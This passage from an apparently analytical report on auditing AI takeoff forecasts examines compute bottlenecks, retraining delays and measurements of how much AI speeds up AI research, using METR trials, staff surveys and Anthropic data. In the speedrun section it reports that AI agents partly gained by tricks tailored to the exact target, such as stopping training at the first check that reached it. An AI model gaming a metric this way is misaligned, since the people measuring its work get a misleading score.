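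An auditor can solve the formula for the ρ that a scenario needs. With equal weights and fixed compute, the multiplier of 25 in *AI 2027* requires a ρ above about −0.22, and the multiplier of 2,000 requires one above −0.09, which is closer to zero than any of the estimates from the wider economy. OpenBrain's compute roughly doubles during 2027, but this only doubles the cap and barely changes the required ρ.

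### Two answers from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that each company had chosen the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for its needs. Under that assumption, if companies shift heavily towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to wages, the two must be fairly easy to substitute for each other.

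In the baseline version, K is research compute and the estimated σ is 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages is associated with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. The corresponding ρ is about 0.6, which implies that a shortage of chips would never cap progress.

The other version counts near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs close in size to the company's largest training runs. As those training runs grow, the same research compute is enough for fewer such experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more experiments, so the cap is 1×, meaning automation does not speed up progress at all.

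The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies responded to cheaper FLOPs by buying far more of them. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so quickly, but companies still devoted more of their spending to them, which suggests that they could not easily do without them.

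Each version leads to a different condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r, the returns to software research, exceed 1. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation for near-frontier experiments, so its very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is mostly automatic. The −0.10 reflects how little headcount changed with relative prices among companies and years with similar training compute.

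The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, that could badly distort the estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu have better data for the baseline, but they point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both helped write, calls their findings inconclusive. An auditor can't take a value of ρ from this work, but it does show that much depends on how large an experiment has to be.

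### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

One of the replies to the objection from Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks, is that AI researchers could learn from smaller experiments. If they could get the same information from runs a tenth of the size, they could do ten times as many, and the cap would rise tenfold, for example from 4× to 40×. This could make a scenario with a large but finite speed-up much more plausible. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off reduction in size does not change the conditions for an explosion. The experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the final training run.

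Davidson's evidence that smaller experiments can be enough is that software progress did not slow as near-frontier experiments became rarer. This evidence is weaker for the years after GPT-4, when the training compute of the best models grew slowly while OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing. OpenAI could therefore probably run more near-frontier experiments in 2025 than in 2023. Josephson's finding that the largest gains need a lot of compute also counts against Davidson's argument.

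Researchers could also choose their experiments better. Davidson expects abundant AI labour to produce better ideas and designs, stop unpromising runs early and optimise every part of the process. After considering such options and discussing them with AI researchers, Davidson finds a cap below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible. Nobody has measured gains of this size. In a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a factor of only 2.5 for this change in *Takeoff Forecast*.

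Davidson's most important reply is that experiments also become more efficient. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. K and L then both double, so Y doubles whatever the value of ρ. The elasticity therefore no longer matters, and the outcome again depends on whether r is above 1.

But this works only if the experiments can stay at the same level of capability. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes the test run and the final run more efficient by the same factor, so a company that keeps building more capable models gets no extra near-frontier experiments. It could stop improving its largest model for a while and use the gain for research instead, but most scenario writers have in mind an explosion in which the models get smarter. Efficiency gains also help experiments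 less because small runs have become more efficient more slowly than large ones. Efficiency gains probably loosen the limit on experiments without removing it.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two in these studies. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output 1.37-fold if ρ is −0.5 and 1.43-fold if ρ is 0.2. A small measurement error could hide that difference, even though output is capped at 4× if ρ is −0.5 and has no cap if ρ is 0.2. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

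Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies gradually reorganise production around whichever input is abundant. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because the company would still have to run experiments to learn whether the new way of working was better.

A more extreme argument is that unlimited AI researchers could do a neural network's calculations in their heads and would not need experiments. Davidson offers this only as a toy example, to show that labour can in principle replace compute completely. It would not help a company with a fixed stock of chips, since an AI model needs far more computation to reason through a multiplication than a chip needs to perform it.

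Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would not seriously slow an explosion in its early stages. The table above only partly supports this. After a 1,000-fold increase in labour, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. The multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher lies between the two. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could deliver five OOMs of effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Ho's estimate of about 15% is within that range.

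### Returns to research when compute stops growing

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill allowed for compute in a simpler way in November 2025, when they estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff. They used the Cobb–Douglas version, in which extra labour always helps but helps less when compute doesn't grow with it. The condition for an explosion is then:

(1 − ε) × r > 1

Here ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. In a competitive market it should equal the share of the research budget that goes to compute. Ho and Whitfill guessed that this share was between 59% and 75%. At their central value of two-thirds, the estimate from OpenAI's data falls from just under 1 to about 0.3, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1.

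At the central value for the compute share, an explosion would require r to be about 3. By their method, that means software must have improved more than 30× a year in the past. Across their range for the compute share, the required rate runs from about 15× to 115× a year. Ho's later best guess for the rate is 10× a year, with an interval of 2× to 50×, so an explosion is possible on these assumptions but not likely.

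The penalty holds only if ρ is exactly zero and experiments don't become more efficient. Ho and Whitfill note that if compute is truly essential, research effort ends up proportional to compute and no value of r is high enough. If Davidson is right about experiments needing less compute, most of the penalty disappears.

Researchers have also estimated the effect of having less compute. These figures show how fast research would go with a tenth of it:

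| Basis | Speed with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| Informal poll of six AI safety researchers, used for *AI 2027* | 60% |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment for leading companies | 40% |
| Ho and Whitfill's compute share of two-thirds | 22% |
| AI Futures Project's best guess for an intelligence explosion (2026) | 17% |

The last figure isn't fully comparable, because it covers a whole explosion, in which less compute could also mean fewer AI researchers and slower retraining. Still, compute is a tighter limit in the later estimates than in the poll behind *AI 2027*.

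The compute budget in *AI 2027* also suggests that experiments are a tight limit. Dean assigns 35% of OpenBrain's compute to experiments and 5% to 10% to running its AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much a 1% increase in that input would raise output. If OpenBrain does this, 1% more experiments would raise its output 3.5 to 7 times as much as 1% more copies of its AI researchers.

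### Measuring the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and call for experiments. A company could randomly give some researchers larger compute budgets than others and compare how much each group improves the software. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. Ho and Whitfill also wanted to know how much software progress comes from data, a question that Patel and Han have since tested at small scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few organisations have enough chips to run tests at the frontier.

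Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute between teams, which would be expensive, or using AI agents in place of some of the human labour. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey could help estimate the weights, but it would provide very little information about ρ because no manager can tell a 1.37-fold improvement from a 1.43-fold one. Even with ten times the labour, the results in the table above range from 2.3× to 3.6×. With 100 times the labour, they range from 3.3× to 17×, a difference that an experiment might detect. No company can hire 100 times as many people for a trial, so using AI agents is probably the only practical way to run one.

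### A forecast driven by compute alone

If compute is the main limit on software progress, a slowdown in chip purchases would also slow software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

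Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and the only input to software research is experiment compute. In the long run:

growth rate of software = r × growth rate of experiment compute

Training compute, experiment compute and time horizon have all grown at roughly steady rates. The growth rate of time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too.

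Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, models with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The lengths of these delays are more informative than the dates, which are extrapolated from the 2019–2025 trend.

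Whitfill and colleagues assume that no software intelligence explosion occurs, so this forecast is not evidence against one. In their model, a million extra AI researchers would make no difference. They acknowledge this and describe the forecast as valid only until such an explosion begins.

Whitfill and colleagues did test one prediction, that the logarithm of time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute among models that share the same software. Across Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They acknowledge that the same straight line would appear in many theoretical models where labour does matter. The result therefore supports their link between compute and capability, but it is not evidence either way on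 whether AI researchers could replace experiments.

An auditor can still use the model as a pessimistic case. A scenario writer who assumes that chip supplies stall should either assume slower software progress too or explain how labour makes up for the missing experiments.

### The time it takes to retrain

If researchers find an algorithm that makes training twice as efficient, the company gets smarter AI researchers only after it trains new models. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining slows an acceleration in software progress but doesn't prevent it.

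Davidson argues that a company can use some of its software gains to shorten training. His median assumption without retraining is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double about six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the training time. Retraining slows the fastest scenarios the most. In a very aggressive scenario, where the pace would have doubled after a single doubling of software, it takes two.

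Davidson also simulated an explosion in which software efficiency initially doubles roughly every month. The simulation ends when capability becomes infinite, which could not happen in reality but is a convenient endpoint.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
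| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 1.5 (and faster initial progress) | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These delays are much longer than an increase from five doublings to six would suggest, because full automation arrives in the simulation while training still takes 30 or 100 days. In the simpler argument, companies have already shortened their runs as progress sped up. A scenario with a sudden jump to automated research should therefore include a longer delay than one with a gradual transition.

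Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and expects it to reach an economic limit of around nine months by about 2027. Faster software progress would give companies a reason to shorten their runs. If a company has to choose its methods at the start of a run, and methods improve at a continuous rate g, it gets the best model for a given deadline by training for 1/g. That is about five months if methods improve 10× a year, and about six weeks if they improve 2× a month.

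AI Futures Project left retraining out of its model until August 2026, when it began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. In the model, better algorithms now produce a more capable AI only after training. The group had developed this change for *Plan A*, where it needed to predict how limits on compute would affect progress. With the change, it reports somewhat slower takeoffs and a lower chance of very fast ones.

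The group also warns that it may have missed similar delays. One of its three forecasters allows for this by giving a 25% chance that the step from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts takes at least six months, whatever the forecasting model predicts. This is a guess, but it seems sensible, since forecasters had published dates for superintelligence for over a year before they included something as basic as the time it takes to train an AI model.

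### Questions for the scenario writer

An auditor can ask for experiment compute, retraining time and the number of model generations, which most software scenarios leave out. *AI 2027* provides enough detail to estimate all three.

In the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain has about 15 million H100-equivalents and uses 35% of them for experiments. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and Dean assumes that training uses 40% of this, so the experiments get about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP a day. OpenBrain's main line of models has used 4 × 10^28 FLOP by then, so a test at 1% of that scale would take all the experiment compute for just over two days. OpenBrain's 600,000 AI researchers would have to share about 14 such tests a month, or 140 at a tenth of the size. The writer should explain which of these sizes is large enough to be useful, and how much better software shrinks the tests. For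 present-day companies, an auditor can compare the experiment budget with Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, which has covered compute use at five leading developers since September 2026.

Retraining would be harder. Training runs get about 20% of OpenBrain's compute, and at that rate, training a new model from scratch with 4 × 10^28 FLOP would take more than a year. If software had become ten times as efficient, an equally capable model would take about 39 days. OpenBrain could also move chips from other work, or keep updating the same model.

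Retraining time limits how many generations of models can be trained within a scenario's timeline. *AI 2027* has nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, with three milestones to reach. If each new model takes 100 days to train, only two can be trained one after the other in that time, even with no gap between runs. With 30-day runs, there is time for nine. Post-training and improvements in runtime efficiency don't require a new model, so a scenario writer could attribute some of the progress to them, but should then say how much of the step to superintelligence they account for.

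## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

In *AI 2027*, software progress runs 5 times as fast once OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a figure its forecasters mostly guessed. AI companies now use AI in much of their research, so an auditor can start comparing such multipliers with measurements. But most of the data are about coding, and writing code eight times as fast does not speed up a company's software progress by the same factor.

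### From 8 times the code to 1.4 times the progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much more research this allowed. The simplest version uses the Cobb–Douglas function:

gain in a researcher's output = (gain in code output)^β

β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa puts it at a half, and the square root of 8 is 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code. If everything else also went 1.3 times as fast, the result would be 3.2×.

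Researchers also need compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested giving labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With the same compute, 2.8 times the labour then makes software progress 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. If software used to supply half of the growth in capability, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, capability grows about 1.4 times as fast.

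| Quantity | Speed-up | Why the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8× | – |
| A researcher's output | 2.8× | Half the job is not coding |
| Software progress | 1.8× | Experiments still need compute |
| Capability overall | 1.4× | Training compute grows no faster than before |

Kwa's estimate of 2.8× hardly depends on whether code can replace other kinds of work, staying between 2.75× and 2.91× across the range of assumptions. If code can't replace other work, researchers will have cut their coding time, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. They also gain many hours for everything else. If code can replace other work, they will have spent most of the day coding, and AI need only have made coding about 5 times as fast.

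The bigger doubt is whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3× and 2.7×. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. Kwa uses a rough figure of 1.8 times as many lines, taken from METR's first trial with developers, and correcting for that as well gives about 1.8× to 2.1×. People also use AI to build things they would not have written by hand, such as a chart of the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5×.

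### METR's trials with developers

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems, at least for coding. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had also been in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, a speed-up of 1.2×. For the 47 new recruits, it cut the time by 4%, a speed-up of 1.04×. Both intervals include a slowdown of 9%, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

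METR thinks these figures are too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to join a study in which they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

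The results are therefore closer to a lower bound for the tools of late 2025 than to an estimate for an AI company a year later. The method also gets harder to use as AI improves, because fewer people will accept being in the control group.

### What AI company staff report

In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, staff estimated how much AI had increased their own output, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4×. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI tools but each employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. Greenblatt considers this equivalence very unlikely.

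The survey also fits badly with Anthropic's own view at the time. By Greenblatt's weights, a true fourfold gain in labour would make software progress 2.1 times as fast, but in the same document Anthropic put the acceleration from AI "well short" of a doubling. Most likely the staff overestimated, or much of their extra output had little value. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey by Anthropic and gave it little weight, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging their own speed-up.

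Greenblatt privately estimated that AI had sped up research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7. With compute unchanged, this would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast.

The surveys may be more useful for tracking how the gain changes than for measuring its size. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's staff had estimated their gain at 1.25×. If they exaggerate by about the same amount each time, the real gain has been growing quickly, even if it is well below 4×. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo weighed the surveys against METR's trials and estimated a gain of 2× for coding.

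### Days with more than 24 hours of work

OpenAI develops Codex, its coding agent, in a public repository, so outsiders can see what its engineers produce. In July 2026, Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each of 7,524 merged changes without AI. It then added up the estimates for each day that each of 41 core contributors worked.

| Quarter | Working days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
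|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 15% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so AI must have helped if the estimates are right. The increase since late 2025 is also too large to be chance. The 2% at the start comes from only two days, so the two quarters after it make a better baseline.

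But the data don't give a speedup multiplier. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or something simpler, so the hours in the table are an upper bound on the time they saved. The estimates are also rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day's work estimated at 24 hours by one model could be estimated at 10 by another.

### The budget at which people overtake agents

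These studies all measure people who use AI. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for agents that work alone on a problem with a numerical score, such as the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun. Agents tend to find a few cheap improvements and then stall, while people keep finding more at a steadier cost. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

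METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors described how long six of their records had taken, which came to about 14 hours for each 1% cut in training time. METR also had an AI model estimate the time for all the recent records, and corrected its estimates upwards because it had underestimated those six. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

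METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026, a run of about 86 seconds, and let each try to beat it. A single attempt could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the use of 32 H100s. METR re-ran the claimed improvements many times because training times vary by chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no improvement. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

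The horizon changes a lot with the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even $14,400 is small compared with the $250,000 or so of human labour that METR estimates has gone into the contest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks tailored to the exact target, such as stopping training at the first check that reached it. The maintainer called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs" but admired one idea, GPT-5.5's redesign of how data is loaded.

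METR concludes that agents alone had made very little difference to the speedrun. It did not test how much agents help people who work with them, so that gain could still be large. The speedrun also differs from research at a large company because its experiments are so cheap. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck.

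The results are probably out of date, because both companies have since released stronger models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Those tasks did not include the speedrun, in which agents have to improve on two years of work by specialists.

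### Faster growth in capability

Another approach is to look at how fast models improve. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Time horizons are also growing faster. They doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means they grow 10× a year instead of 3.3×. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

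The faster trend in the ECI isn't evidence that AI is speeding up research. It began in September 2024, months before METR found that AI tools were slowing experienced developers down, so AI help can't have caused it. The cause was reasoning training, which people invented.

Compute was also growing throughout, so a rise in capability shows how fast effective compute is growing, not how much of that growth comes from software. Suppose that before reasoning models, training compute grew 5× a year and software 3×. Effective compute then grew by 1.18 OOMs a year while the ECI rose by 6 points, or about 5 points per OOM. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year requires 2.75 OOMs. If software explains the whole speedup, subtracting 0.70 OOMs for training compute leaves 2.05 for software, or more than 100× a year. This is twice the upper end of Anson Ho's very wide interval, so software is probably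 not the whole explanation.

Reinforcement learning accounts for some of it, because developers started with a small reinforcement learning budget and could increase that budget much faster than 5× a year. *METR Time Horizons* made this argument early in 2026, when time horizons were already growing about 10× a year, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. That could mean AI help has replaced reinforcement learning as the cause, or that companies still had room to spend more on reinforcement learning.

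The acceleration may also be narrower than a single index suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Much research work is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, the researchers considered none of them useful. Even code that passes automated tests may not be acceptable to the people who maintain a project. METR's *Notes* describe a check from March 2026 in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

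### Inside Anthropic

An outsider can separate the causes better with a company's internal figures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied its data on compute, staffing and unreleased models. METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this:

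- Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the unreleased models, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate.

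Few people had expected so large an effect. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public estimate in August was below 2×, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers to double the company's pace of AI progress. Because training compute is not growing any faster, software progress would have to be 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research labour would have to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the labour gain may need to be about 10× by now. Anthropic's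 staff informally report a gain of about 12×.

That is four times Kwa's estimate from July. AI has improved since then, and Kwa counted only its help with code, but the difference is large for a few months. Another input may also have grown faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this input is experiment compute, which METR's point about training compute does not cover. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Suppose researcher productivity and experiment compute increase by the same factor. By Greenblatt's weights, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, so AI's share is 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts it below half.

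If Anthropic needed extra chips to get much of its acceleration, a company in a scenario with fixed hardware would get less acceleration from the same AI.

### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project checks its scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. In August 2026 it judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The scenario's largest error was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI. The speed-up of software research was also well behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

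This is a good result for a forecast from April 2025. It supports the group's expectations about chips, benchmarks and AI companies up to the middle of 2026. But the scenario's software-driven phase doesn't begin until March 2027, so the grade is not evidence about the 19 and 95 years of human-only research, or about multipliers of 25 and above. Someone who had predicted the same events up to March 2027 and a slowdown afterwards would have received the same grade.

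METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their view of how much AI speeds up overall progress, the measure that bears most directly on the later phase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

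The 1.7× figure depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. With Tadepalli's lower share, the figure falls to 1.4× or less, and much of the five-month lead could disappear.

The 1.7× figure is also a speed-up of overall progress, while the multipliers in *AI 2027* apply only to software. If software normally accounts for half to two-thirds of progress, a 1.7× overall speed-up means software is improving 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. By the same conversion, the scenario's multiplier of 5 in March 2027 would make overall progress 3 to 3.7 times as fast, which should be visible in the ECI and in time horizons even if companies keep their internal data secret.

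## Auditing a scenario that relies on software progress

By late 2026, an auditor has several past rates of software progress, some estimates of what limits it, and early measurements of how much AI speeds it up. None of these is precise, but together they let the auditor work out how far a scenario departs from the past and which assumption matters most.

### The procedure

1. Find the growth in effective compute that the story needs. If the writer gives only a comparison, convert it. By Davidson and Houlden's reckoning, for example, a jump like the one from GPT-3.5 to o3 is about three orders of magnitude (OOMs).
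2. Subtract the growth in training compute. A company's total chip stock is the wrong figure here, because the company may use its new chips to serve customers or run experiments.
3. Divide the remainder by the length of the story in years.
4. Choose a past rate to compare it with. If training compute keeps growing, 3× to 10× a year is reasonable. If it stays constant, start from about 1.6× and go higher only for gains from data or post-training that the writer can identify.
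5. Divide the required rate by the past rate, both in OOMs a year, to get the acceleration.
6. Check that acceleration against experiment compute, retraining time and the ceiling on efficiency.

Steps 1 to 5 amount to one formula:

acceleration = (E − C) ÷ (T × p)

E is the growth in effective compute and C is the growth in training compute, both in OOMs. T is the number of years, and p is the past rate of software progress in OOMs per year. The past rate should come from a period when AI did little of the research, or the auditor will count AI's help twice.

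### Four orders of magnitude in one year

Suppose a company's effective compute grows by 4 OOMs during 2027 while its training compute grows 3.4×, or 0.53 OOMs. Software progress must then account for the remaining 3.5 OOMs or so, about 2,900×.

| Past rate | OOMs a year | Years of past progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.20 | 17 |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7 |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.5 |

The story lasts one year, so the last column is also the acceleration. The 3× and 10× rows fit this story best because training compute is growing. If the company instead used its new chips to run AI researchers and kept its training runs the same size, the 1.6× row would apply. There would also be nothing to subtract in step 2, so software would have to supply all 4 OOMs, which is almost 20 years of progress at that rate.

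For comparison, Cotra estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's software progress was 2 to 3 times as fast as it would need to be if the company's overall pace were not accelerating. An auditor who believes the 10× rate will therefore find the scenario only a little ahead of what may already be happening, while one who believes the 3× rate will find that it requires more than twice the largest acceleration in Cotra's range.

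The company needs more research labour to reach these speeds. Its experiment compute presumably grows about 3.4× too, close to OpenAI's 3.7× a year from 2022 to 2025, so experiments alone would not explain a break in the trend. The constant-elasticity production function gives the labour required. With equal weights for labour and compute, an acceleration of a takes this much extra labour relative to the old trend:

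L = (2 × a^ρ − 1)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily labour replaces compute. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L = a².

| Past rate | Acceleration | Labour at ρ = −0.5 | Labour at ρ = −0.2 | Labour at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 17× | no amount is enough | 22,000× | 290× |
| 3× | 7.3× | no amount is enough | 200× | 53× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 180× | 18× | 12× |

At a past rate of 10×, the scenario is possible at all three values of ρ. At 3×, it is impossible if ρ is −0.5, because progress can then be at most 4 times as fast. The writer should say how many AI researchers the company runs and on which chips, and the auditor can compare the answer with this table.

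Retraining is a tighter constraint. If each new model takes 100 days to train, the company can train three in a row during the year, and each must be about 14 times as efficient as the last. With 30-day runs, it can train twelve, and each needs to be only about twice as efficient as the last. A writer who wants 100-day runs therefore has to explain where three such large improvements come from, or attribute much of the gain to post-training.

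The scenario's 3.5 OOMs of software progress are well below the ceiling of 6 to 16 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden estimated, but they may exceed the limit in GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that GATE's default setting allows software to become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025, which is 4 OOMs of progress. Two years of progress at 3× a year would use up nearly 1 of those OOMs before the story starts, so the scenario would exceed the limit by about half an OOM. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's limit far too low, but neither side has much evidence.

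So the scenario requires software to progress 3.5 to 7 times as fast as before, averaged over the year. If the acceleration builds gradually, the pace in December has to be higher than that average.

### Converting AI 2027's 118 years

*AI 2027* is harder to audit because its takeoff supplement measures progress in years of human-only research. The obvious conversion is to apply a past rate of progress to the 118 median years between superhuman coder and superintelligence, which gives 56 OOMs at a constant 3× a year and 24 OOMs even at 1.6×. Both results exceed the highest ceilings anyone has proposed, which are 12 OOMs (the default in Davidson's 2023 model) and 16 OOMs (the top of Davidson and Houlden's range).

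This does not refute the forecast, because Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for diminishing returns. In their model, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the value of AI researchers a fixed number of times, r, and their median estimate of r is 4.

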